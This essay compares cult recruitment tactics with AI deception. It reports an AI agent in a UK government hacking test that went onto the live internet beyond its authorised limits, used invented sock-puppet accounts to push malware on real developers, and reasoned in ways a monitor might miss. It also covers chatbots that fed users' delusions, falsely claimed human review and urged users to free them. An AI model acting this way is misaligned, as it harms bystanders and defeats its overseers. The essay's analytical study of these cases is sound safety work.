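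Shincheonji, a South Korean Christian movement, used disguise more systematically. It teaches that only its founder, Lee Man-hee, can interpret the Book of Revelation. Christianity Today obtained internal figures showing about 240,000 members in 2019. The movement recruited heavily from other churches by inviting people to Bible studies or cultural programmes without mentioning its name. Some of the other students were secretly members, and they stayed close to the newcomer. They served the same purpose as the second and third callers in a phantom-hacker fraud, because a newcomer who asked a classmate for an honest opinion might be asking a member. In Britain, members carried out street surveys without saying who they were, according to Human Rights Without Frontiers' *UK Shincheonji Church*.

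Three former members of Shincheonji sued for damages, and the Seosan branch of Daejeon District Court gave the first ruling on 14 January 2020. Introvigne (2020) covers it in *Deception, New Religious Movements, and Claims for Damages*. News & Joy's *Korean judge rules in favor of SCJ victim* (2020) reports that the judge found that approaching members of other churches while concealing the link to Shincheonji went beyond religious freedom and was illegal. But he awarded damages to only one plaintiff, who received 5 million won (about $4,200), and rejected the claims of the other two.

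The Supreme Court of Korea (2022) overturned the part of the ruling that went against the church and sent it back to Daejeon District Court. It also dismissed the other two plaintiffs' appeals. According to a summary by Introvigne, an Italian sociologist who often defends new religions, the judges said that covert recruitment is illegal if it takes away a person's freedom to choose a religion, which depends on factors such as their age, education, religious experience and relationship with the recruiters. They thought the recruiters' conduct in this case might deserve "social and ethical condemnation", but the plaintiff had found out during the classes that the group was Shincheonji, then studied for six more months and stayed as a member for about a year and a half.

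The case therefore depended on what it means to stay after learning the truth. Introvigne argues that nobody could join Shincheonji by mistake, because applicants must pass an exam of 300 questions on its doctrines. This is a good answer to the claim that members never knew what they had joined, but a less convincing defence of hiding the group's name at the start. If Lofland and Stark are right that attachment comes before belief, then by the time newcomers learn the name, they already have friends in the group and have studied for months. Those friends are also the people most likely to offer them an explanation for the lie.

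Shincheonji's members told scholars that their concealment when recruiting was a response to hostile media and organised campaigns against them. They also cited St Paul's statement that the Lord will come "as a thief in the night". According to Introvigne, some members saw that each exposed deception brought more hostility, which seemed to justify further concealment. The movement has since begun to recruit under its own name.

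Members could see such lies as protection because of what they believed about the listener. Barker (2018) explains in *The Unification Church* that, according to the church, people have been born into families centred on Lucifer instead of God since the fall of Adam and Eve. If that were true, a stranger who walked away when they heard Moon's name would be turning down a rescue because of prejudices that Satan had encouraged. A member who hid the name would be removing an obstacle, much as a parent might hide medicine in a child's food. The stranger could hear the truth later, once they were able to understand it.

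This reasoning lets the deceiver discount the listener's objections in advance, so a refusal becomes further proof that the person needs saving. It is hard to know how many members thought this way, because current members have a reason to describe their motives kindly and former ones may prefer to remember themselves as victims. But many were probably deceived themselves. In Studs Terkel Radio Archive's *Barbara and Betty Underwood discuss their book "Hostage to Heaven"*, an interview with a former member and her mother, the broadcaster Studs Terkel said that when a smiling young person sold him flowers at an airport, he knew he was "being had by someone who's being had".

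Judging whether the speaker is sincere therefore gives little protection. The flower seller may show no sign of lying about the mission because they believe in it. Similarly, a person who passes on an AI's false warning may be honest, but a colleague who trusts them still has no evidence that the danger exists.

### Scientists in Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, five members of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. One of the five was a heart surgeon, and three had studied physics. Other members with scientific training had made the sarin.

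Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school run by Shoko Asahara. He came to teach that a nuclear war was approaching and that Aum could prevent it if enough people reached a high spiritual level under his guidance. Later he emphasized surviving the war more than preventing it. All 25 of the group's candidates lost in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, and his teaching became more hostile to the outside world. Asahara also claimed that enemies were attacking Aum with poison gas while its own chemists were producing it.

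Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a 2011 report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found that once Aum's top members had turned to violence, they readily brought other leaders with them and persuaded, isolated or killed those who disagreed. One interviewee, Tomomasa Nakagawa, gave up his medical career for Aum in 1989. Within months, he helped kill Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer representing members' families, along with Sakamoto's wife and baby son.

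Asahara gave his followers a protective reason even for murder. *Poa* is a Buddhist term for guiding a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth, but he used it to mean killing someone to save them from the bad karma they would otherwise build up. Members who accepted this could think they were helping the person they killed.

The predicted catastrophe only partly explains why scientists joined Aum. Several described mystical experiences. Kenichi Hirose, one of the physicists in the subway attack, said he had one soon after reading Asahara's books. The sense of danger and mission probably did more to keep scientists in the group and justify each new order than to recruit them. Scientists were a small minority of Aum's thousands of members, so the case does not show that they are unusually easy to recruit. Those who joined ran experiments on chemicals, but their scientific training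 did not lead them to test the group's central claims about the war, its enemies and Asahara's insight, which they took on trust.

Fear of a real danger can serve the same purpose as a prophecy. A more recent example is the Zizians, a small group that emerged among people worried about AI. Prosecutors have linked members of the group to several killings.

### What a shared enemy does

A shared enemy gives strangers something in common. Jennifer Bosson and colleagues found in 2006 that students felt closer to a stranger after learning that they both mildly disliked a third person than after learning that they both mildly liked him. A recruiter can use this effect before the newcomer has accepted any doctrine. The Unification Church's political enemy was communism, which Moon taught was satanic and which many Americans with no interest in his theology already opposed. Soviet intelligence used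 the same effect in the 1920s with Operation Trust, a fake underground movement that attracted the regime's real opponents.

Recruits who believe in an enemy can also use that belief to explain criticism. One convert whom Lofland and Stark studied, a soldier in Oklahoma, wrote to his family about his new faith, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He was deeply hurt at first. Then he recalled that other members had suffered similar rejection and compared it with what Jesus had suffered. He decided that her letter showed how blind people were to God, so her objection strengthened his belief without his having to answer it.

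People discount outside critics even without a doctrine that tells them to. In 2002 experiments by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, Australians reacted more defensively to the same criticism of Australians when they thought it came from a foreigner rather than an Australian. In a 2004 follow-up by Hornsey and Armin Imani, foreign critics with a lot of experience of Australia were received no better than those with none. It mattered more whether people thought the critic meant well. A recruiter who names an enemy gives recruits a reason to think that critics don't mean well.

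Finally, a shared enemy can make checking look like disloyalty. If members believe Satan is trying to destroy the group, they may see phoning a former member to hear their side as talking to the enemy. When new converts in Lofland and Stark's group began to waver, committed members helped them through what the members called an "attack of Satan". Converts could then treat their doubts as evidence of Satan's power and no longer had to ask whether those doubts were justified. This effect has less experimental evidence than the other two, but accounts from inside several groups describe it.

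A real enemy can produce the same reactions. Companies face spies, and a security team may have good reason to keep an investigation secret from a suspect. It has much less reason to forbid all outside advice, even from people the supposed enemy could not have reached.

Barker found that members of the Unification Church could discuss things with her that they could hardly discuss with anyone else, because she lived among them but did not belong. They regarded outsiders as satanic, and if they confided doubts to another member, that member might feel obliged to tell the leaders.

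## What has an AI agent told real people to get its way?

In July 2026 an AI agent invented several people and used them to pressure software developers to accept harmful code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent was taking a test set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, and the developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent did not pose as their protector, but it copied a method fraudsters use to make checking seem unnecessary.

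### A hacking test with an open internet connection

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it work through a long task by itself. AISI tests how well agents can hack by giving them a simulated computer network and a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data on it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

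The 43 runs were not independent, so nine out of 43, or about one in five, is not a reliable rate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had failed to solve its challenge by the permitted routes. It searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and wrongly concluded that a small open-source project called myNetwork was connected to the test. Anyone can read the project's code and propose a change, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent believed it could take control of a machine in the test network if the maintainer accepted its code.

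### What the agent wrote

The agent offered the harmful code as a fix for a crash. *Incident Report*, Willison's (2026) blog post about AISI's longer technical paper, reproduces the paper's timeline and several of the messages. In the first message, the agent wrote that it had done "a quick self-review" and believed the change was ready.

The agent then emailed the project's maintainer and another developer under invented names. In some of the emails it tried to persuade them to accept the change, and some contained harmful files. It also posted a fake automated notice, meant for other AI agents, saying that the change was already approved and only waiting to be added.

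Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware. The agent replied that nothing in the change downloaded or executed anything, and wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

A few minutes later, the agent commented from a second account, posing as a myNetwork user who had personally reviewed the code and seen no malware. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's paper, it delayed the comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

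The agent also changed its story. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays reporting by Reuters, it said the suspicious code was left over from private testing and kept insisting that the maintainer accept the change. In saying so, the agent admitted what it had denied in its first reply. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent claimed to have corrected an accident but had replaced the harmful code with a new version of it. Anyone who first looked at the change after that would have been judging different code from what Demir had warned about.

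### How Demir checked

Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI. He told Reuters that after reading the replies from both accounts, he began to doubt his conclusion. He was right and had technical knowledge, but as far as he could tell, two people who had read the same code disagreed with him.

He went back to the code instead of trying to work out whether the two accounts were honest. He ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful software should not be able to reach anything valuable, and used a copy of Claude to help evaluate it. The code was malicious, as he had first thought. The maintainer confirmed this and closed the proposal for security reasons.

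Running the code tested the agent's central claim directly, regardless of how many accounts vouched for the change, but it was also risky. According to AISI's technical paper, when a suspicious outsider, apparently Demir, tested some of the agent's code, the agent briefly gained access to his sandbox. If he had run the same test on an ordinary laptop, the agent could have achieved its goal.

AISI found no evidence that the agent had harmed anyone. AISI learned of the attack on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped all the related runs within about an hour. Nobody had been using dedicated monitoring to watch the agents. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, some of which came from a student who had no duty to look.

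### How close was this to a protective cover story?

The agent's messages supplied most of the parts of a pitch, though some of them only in a weak form.

| What the agent claimed | Who seemed to be speaking | Part of the pitch |
|---|---|---|
| The software crashes and this change fixes it | A volunteer programmer | A minor threat, a helper and the requested act |
| I have reviewed the change and it is ready | The same volunteer | A reason not to check |
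| You should accept the change | Invented people writing by email | The requested act again |
| Nothing in the change downloads or runs anything | The volunteer | A reason to ignore the warning |
| I reviewed the code myself and saw no malware | A user of the software | A false independent check |
| The suspicious code was left over from private testing | The volunteer | An innocent explanation, so that the request could stand |

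The threat was only a software bug, and the helper was a stranger doing an unpaid favour. No message said that the maintainer was in danger, that an enemy was involved or that the agent was on his side against anyone. The case therefore gives no direct evidence that an AI would choose a rescue story or that one would work. The agent also did not seek out safety-minded people. It picked the maintainer because it had made a mistake about his project.

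The agent's approach more closely resembles the methods fraudsters use to prevent a check. A caller posing as a bank relies on urgency and secrecy, which would have been little use here because the discussion was public and a crash in a small project is no emergency. Instead, the agent implied that the maintainer did not need to inspect the code because an independent user already had. Phantom-hacker gangs also fake independent confirmation, but they need several people or voices, while the agent needed only a second account. Human attackers had already used sock puppets to wear down the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool.

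In this episode, the honest warning came from Demir, who described a threat to the maintainer and asked them to refuse to act. The agent responded by making Demir look careless and outnumbered. A deceptive AI could do the same to a researcher who had found something wrong with it, without inventing any danger.

Demir's doubt is the only sign that the agent's messages influenced anyone, and it comes from his own later account. One student's wavering and one maintainer's refusal are weak evidence of how persuasive AI systems are. Researchers have measured that in controlled experiments.

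### How much did the test conditions matter?

AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and given the agents internet access. Companies don't offer these models to the public with either of those settings. The filters might well have stopped the agent from writing the harmful code, but it is less clear that they would stop a model from posting a polite comment under a second name.

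In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave agents the instructions for an easier version of the challenge. According to Constantin's summary of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which accompanied AISI's own follow-up investigation, the faulty instructions prohibited the intended route. This made an honest solution very difficult, if not impossible. But AISI found that in some runs agents exceeded the limits of the test even when they had the instructions they needed.

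Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that describing such agents as "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. This describes the agent's goal well, which as far as anyone can tell was to finish the task. Social engineering is an ordinary part of hacking, and nobody had told the agent to avoid it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws the more worrying conclusion from the same facts that agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when they looked useful, even though the developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

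The two views are compatible, because an agent can lie to strangers to complete its assigned task without having any secret plan. The incident can't show how an agent would behave if it had aims of its own, or how often ordinary users' agents do anything similar. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

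The answer matters more for judging how dangerous the agent was than for judging whether the messages were deceptive. They seem to meet all three conditions of Chen and colleagues' narrower definition. The agent knew that the second reviewer did not exist, whether or not it thought the maintainer was real, and it timed the comment to create a false impression.

### Replaying the attack

AISI later tried to find out how the agent had interpreted the evidence it had. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, restarted the task from just before the agent submitted its harmful change. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with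 no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. A simulator with no internet connection generated the responses to the model's actions.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 edits it went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

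Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

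A supervisor who paused one of these agents and asked about its plan could therefore get an honest, accurate and reassuring answer about right and wrong, and then see the agent carry on regardless. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but the researchers could not test this without details of the training.

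In their written reasoning, the models considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 discussed whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking he was not. For instance, his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that he was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to go ahead.

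Such reasoning can mislead an agent's supervisors even if the agent never addresses them. Some monitoring systems check a model's written reasoning for bad intentions, and a model that has concluded "these people are not real" may not appear to have any. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident.

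One flaw in the replays is that the maintainer really was simulated, so a model that realised this could attack without meaning to hurt anyone. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often. They argue that evaluators should still count such attacks as important evidence, partly because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they are not, as the agent did in July when it took the real maintainer for a simulated one.

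Suspecting a test can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack at all, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, which may account for part of the improvement. Anthropic also ran replays and, according to Constantin, found that its newer models began the attack far less often. It would be useful to know how much of that improvement would remain if the models were sure nobody was watching. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so METR can review the incident independently.

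### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known earlier case, involving GPT-4, is much smaller. Before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether it could acquire resources and carry out tasks by itself. In one test, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then falsely told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

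This deception succeeded, unlike the one in July 2026, but it was much easier. The worker was doing a small paid job and had little reason to refuse. The model appealed to the worker's sympathy and did not claim there was any danger. It also needed much less independence, because a researcher carried out the actions on the website.

The worker's suspicion was right, but he asked the only party with a reason to deceive him. Demir's suspicion was no stronger, but he had something to test besides the speaker's word.

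### Pressure without a disguise

In early 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun also asked a human maintainer to accept its code, a change to the popular chart-drawing library matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions to act on behalf of the person who sets them up. The maintainer rejected the change. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

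Rathbun presented the refusal as prejudice against AI and tried to damage the maintainer's reputation over it. It did not pretend to be human or promise to protect anyone, but this was still manipulation because it worked through pressure. The maintainer worried about what strangers, or other AI systems, might conclude about him from the post, and checking who was behind the account would not have removed that pressure.

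Someone claiming to be the agent's operator came forward six days later and denied telling it to write such attacks, according to the blog AI Weirdness. The instructions this person published were not obviously hostile. If the account is true, the agent turned to public shaming on its own, much as the Mythos 5 agent turned to sock puppets. The denial is hard to confirm, because an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it too.

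### When the warning is true

The message closest to a protective pitch comes from a simulation. Lynch and colleagues placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was closing his business and hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model helped send the investors a misleading notice. It then found stronger evidence of the fraud and passed the facts to the lawyer handling the closure. Although the founder had told it to stop, it also warned investors not to rely on the notice.

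The warning named a threat and asked people to act. It came from an AI that was disobeying the person in charge of it, but in the fictional scenario it was true. An investor who received it could have confirmed this from the company's bank statements, but not by judging the AI's motives or obedience.

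## What do chatbots that enlisted their own users show?

In 2025 some ChatGPT users came to believe that their chatbot was conscious, or that it had helped them discover something the world urgently needed to know, and they began to work on its behalf. Unlike the AI agents that pressured programmers while trying to finish an assigned task, these chatbots had no task except to carry on a conversation, yet their stories came closer to a full protective pitch. Some featured a trapped AI that only the user could rescue.

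### Spiral personas

Adele Lopez collected many such cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which she published in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She kept finding chatbot characters with the same interests, especially spirals and their own self-awareness, and called them Spiral personas.

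Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025 and only a few until the start of April, when they suddenly multiplied. Most began with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. A typical user later said that their chatbot had "awakened" in April. In May the user introduced it on Reddit with a long statement the chatbot had written about itself, and by June the two had a joint project. By July some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

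The projects took several forms, and users often combined them:

- spreading "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots;
- saving "spores", files that describe one persona so that a user can recreate it later or on another company's model;
- starting online groups and publishing manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models;
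- arguing for AI rights.

Lopez was most comfortable with the personas that argued for rights. She thought they were mostly honest about it, and that the cause often matched something the user already valued.

Lopez's sample shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She went looking for cases, and she could not find people who talked to a persona privately or lost interest after a day. She saw only a few transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot proposed a project. She lists likely risk factors, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but she relied on what people chose to reveal about themselves and had no comparison group. She also writes that the projects were more spread out in time than her monthly sequence suggests, and that she arranged the phases in sequence to tell the story.

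### What is spreading, and what do users believe?

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, and she thinks most of them do so by reinforcing false beliefs. One commenter objected that she had studied the texts and said little about what users thought of them. If you believed that a conscious being was in trouble and that posting strange messages would help it, you might well post them. The commenter argued that this would be misguided altruism, and that calling it parasitism hides the user's reason for posting. Describing Christianity as a text that makes people copy it would similarly leave out that Christians think it is true.

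Lopez replied that most of these users seemed to take the ideas at least somewhat seriously. She thought they acted partly out of altruism and partly out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. She had avoided discussing individuals' beliefs because she did not want to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostility. Those are good reasons, but they don't answer the commenter's main point. A manifesto looks the same whether the person who posts it believes it, half believes it or is enjoying the game.

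Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, accepts the comparison with parasites but thinks Lopez misidentified the parasite. He argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of text and ideas, which can pass through both people and models much as a virus passes through cells, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincere in asking for peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spreads by exploiting people. The pattern may spread because people repost sincere pleas.

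Douglas also made testable predictions. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship should do its user less harm, since it lasts only if that person keeps coming back. One that spreads through training data can do more harm and still spread, because the user only has to upload the text once. He expected distinct variants to appear within about a year, and wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would count against his view. The biology may turn out to be a poor guide, but his point about sincerity doesn't depend on it, since chain letters have spread for a century by promising luck without having any intentions of their own.

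### Allan Brooks and the fate of the world

Journalists have documented individual cases in much more detail than Lopez could. Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, began discussing the number pi with ChatGPT in May 2025 after a question from his son. According to Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, published by CNN in September 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, and then that the two of them had found a huge flaw in internet security and had to warn people at once. It named government agencies and academics for him to contact and often gave him their details.

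Hardly anyone answered. ChatGPT explained away mockery by telling Brooks that some people always laugh at what threatens "their comfort, their expertise or their status". He repeatedly asked it for what he called reality checks, and each time it assured him that the discovery was real. After about three weeks he asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which cast doubt on the story. He confronted ChatGPT, and it eventually admitted that none of it was true.

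Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he reports that ChatGPT had told Brooks the world's fate was in his hands. He also reports that after Brooks realised he had been misled and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation inside the company. When Brooks asked if this was true, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later it said that the conversation was marked for human review.

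ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot cannot request a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks was trying to reach someone outside the conversation, and ChatGPT offered to do it for him, much as a fake bank official might offer to put a victim through to the police. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and the first personal reply told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

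### Eugene Torres and the confession

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that we live in a computer simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of Kashmir Hill's New York Times article. Longreads (2025) quotes ChatGPT telling him that the world had been built "to contain you" but had failed to do so.

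eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* adds that it called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. It suggested that he give up his friends and family and change his medication, and agreed that he would be able to fly if he believed it hard enough. Within a week, Torres says, a message urging him to get mental health support appeared and quickly vanished. ChatGPT explained it away, according to Tom's Hardware.

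When Torres later challenged it, ChatGPT wrote: "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It claimed to have done the same to 12 other people. It then said it was reforming itself and gave him a plan to expose OpenAI, which included telling journalists. Hill reported that Torres still believed he was talking to a conscious AI and now saw it as his mission to stop OpenAI from removing the AI's morality.

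The confession may have sounded to Torres like the first honest thing ChatGPT had told him, but there is no evidence that the 12 earlier victims existed. It replaced one recruiting story, in which Torres was a Breaker, with another, in which he was a whistleblower and the company was the enemy. A con artist can gain trust for a bigger lie by admitting to a small one, and this admission had the same effect, whatever produced it.

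Gruber (2025) objects to Hill's claim that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. He thinks her article gives plenty of evidence that the chatbot fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Torres had no history of mental illness that might explain the delusions, but a single case can't show what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

### James builds the chatbot a home

James, a married father who works in technology in New York State, asked CNN to use only his middle name. In May 2025 he began thought experiments with ChatGPT about the future of AI. He was already considering whether an AI could be conscious when the chatbot surprised him by remembering earlier chats, because he didn't know that OpenAI had expanded its memory. "And that's when I was like, I need to get you out of here," he told CNN.

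James spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement. He planned to move ChatGPT onto it and free what he called the digital god from its prison. ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and gave him commands to copy into the machine. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT praised this as a "disarming" choice and wrote that it "buys us time".

So James told a cover story as well as believing one, and the chatbot helped him maintain it. He stopped when he read the New York Times article about Brooks and recognised himself in it. He now thinks that an earlier conversation about conscious AI had set off a role-play without his noticing. Michigan Public (2026) quotes him as saying, "I got dopamine from every prompt".

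### What the three stories share

| Element | Brooks | Torres | James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special role | The world's fate was in his hands | A "Breaker", later a whistleblower | The AI's rescuer |
| Trapped or threatened AI | None | Later, an AI whose morality OpenAI might remove | A "digital god" in a prison |
| Hostile company | None | OpenAI, which he should expose | Only implied by the prison |
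| Urgency | Warn the authorities at once | Little reported | The false story "buys us time" |
| Outsiders who would not understand | People who laugh feel threatened | Friends and family he should leave | A wife who must not know |

Only the special role and the dismissal of outsiders, both of which cults also use, are clear in all three cases. Brooks's story had no threatened AI or hostile company, and he tried to report the problem to OpenAI as soon as he understood it. James seems to have supplied the rescue plot himself, at least at first. Reporters also chose these cases because they were dramatic, so the overlap is weak evidence of what chatbots usually tell people.

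### Chat logs and interviews

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand, and their labels matched the model's about 78% of the time. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

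Many participants feared that the developer would erase "their" chatbot. Based on the logs, Moore and colleagues thought these fears fuelled delusions about AI companies. In the worst case, a man believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and that he had to kill its employees. He died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Other Stanford researchers (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) interviewed nine people about their delusional spirals for 60 to 90 minutes each, starting in November 2025. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* reports that participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a big theory. Some then contacted outsiders, publicised the work or tried to patent it. In a poster on the study, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), one participant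 said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". Another recalled having "a job I needed to be doing". Some rejected their families' concerns.

Unlike Lopez's posts, the interviews show that at least some users really believed the story and acted on it. But they covered only nine people, all from an online community for people who had been through a spiral, where they may have learned to describe their experiences in similar terms. The interviews don't independently confirm the chat logs either, since many of the same people took part in both studies.

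### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Spiral personas sometimes asked users to argue for AI rights. In August 2025, a much larger group of users campaigned for one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August and restored it for paying users within days, after an outcry under the hashtag #keep4o. Lopez at first thought that GPT-4o had been lucky, but later wrote that she was no longer sure.

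The users' own reasons seem enough to explain the campaign without a plot by the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts in the campaign's first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% mentioned depending on it for work. Many users also resented losing their choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. However, more than half the posts fitted none of the study's categories, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users.

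OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement complained of broken promises and too little warning, which are ordinary consumer grievances. Fortune (2026) reported that during a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat.

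*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users cited their long relationships with GPT-4o and argued that its replacements were inadequate and OpenAI's decisions unreasonable. They could point to real signs of hostility from the company. OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, and a member of its technical staff later posted that he hoped the model "dies soon".

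Some campaigners knew they were talking to an AI. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, one subscriber wrote that the model had never pretended to be anything else and had helped them through very hard times. Neither Lai nor Wu examined users' private chats, so they can't rule out that GPT-4o encouraged some people to campaign, but there is no sign that most of them needed encouragement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, users' attachment is a safety problem even if the model never asks them for anything.

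### Does a recruiting story need a plan?

One chatbot asked a man to free it, but that does not show that it wanted to be free. Lopez thinks it more likely that the personas' behaviour mostly emerged without a plan than that they are deliberately preparing for a takeover. Some of her evidence does seem to suggest intent. People with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and in one exchange two personas switched to an encoding that their users probably could not read.

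Flattery and role-play could explain most of this behaviour. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are good, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. If a model also continues whatever scene the user sets up, it will tell a user who mentions *The Matrix* that they live in a false world they can escape, and it will play a trapped AI in need of rescue for a user who wonders about conscious AI. Lopez tried a few of the seed prompts and found that about half brought out the right kind of persona. She also found personas that opposed the spiral religion, apparently because their users did.

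A chatbot's delusional messages can also make its own later messages more likely to be delusional. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 19 people, largely the same logs as the earlier study, to model how much one delusional message raises the chance of later ones and how quickly that effect fades. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started out much weaker and lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns.

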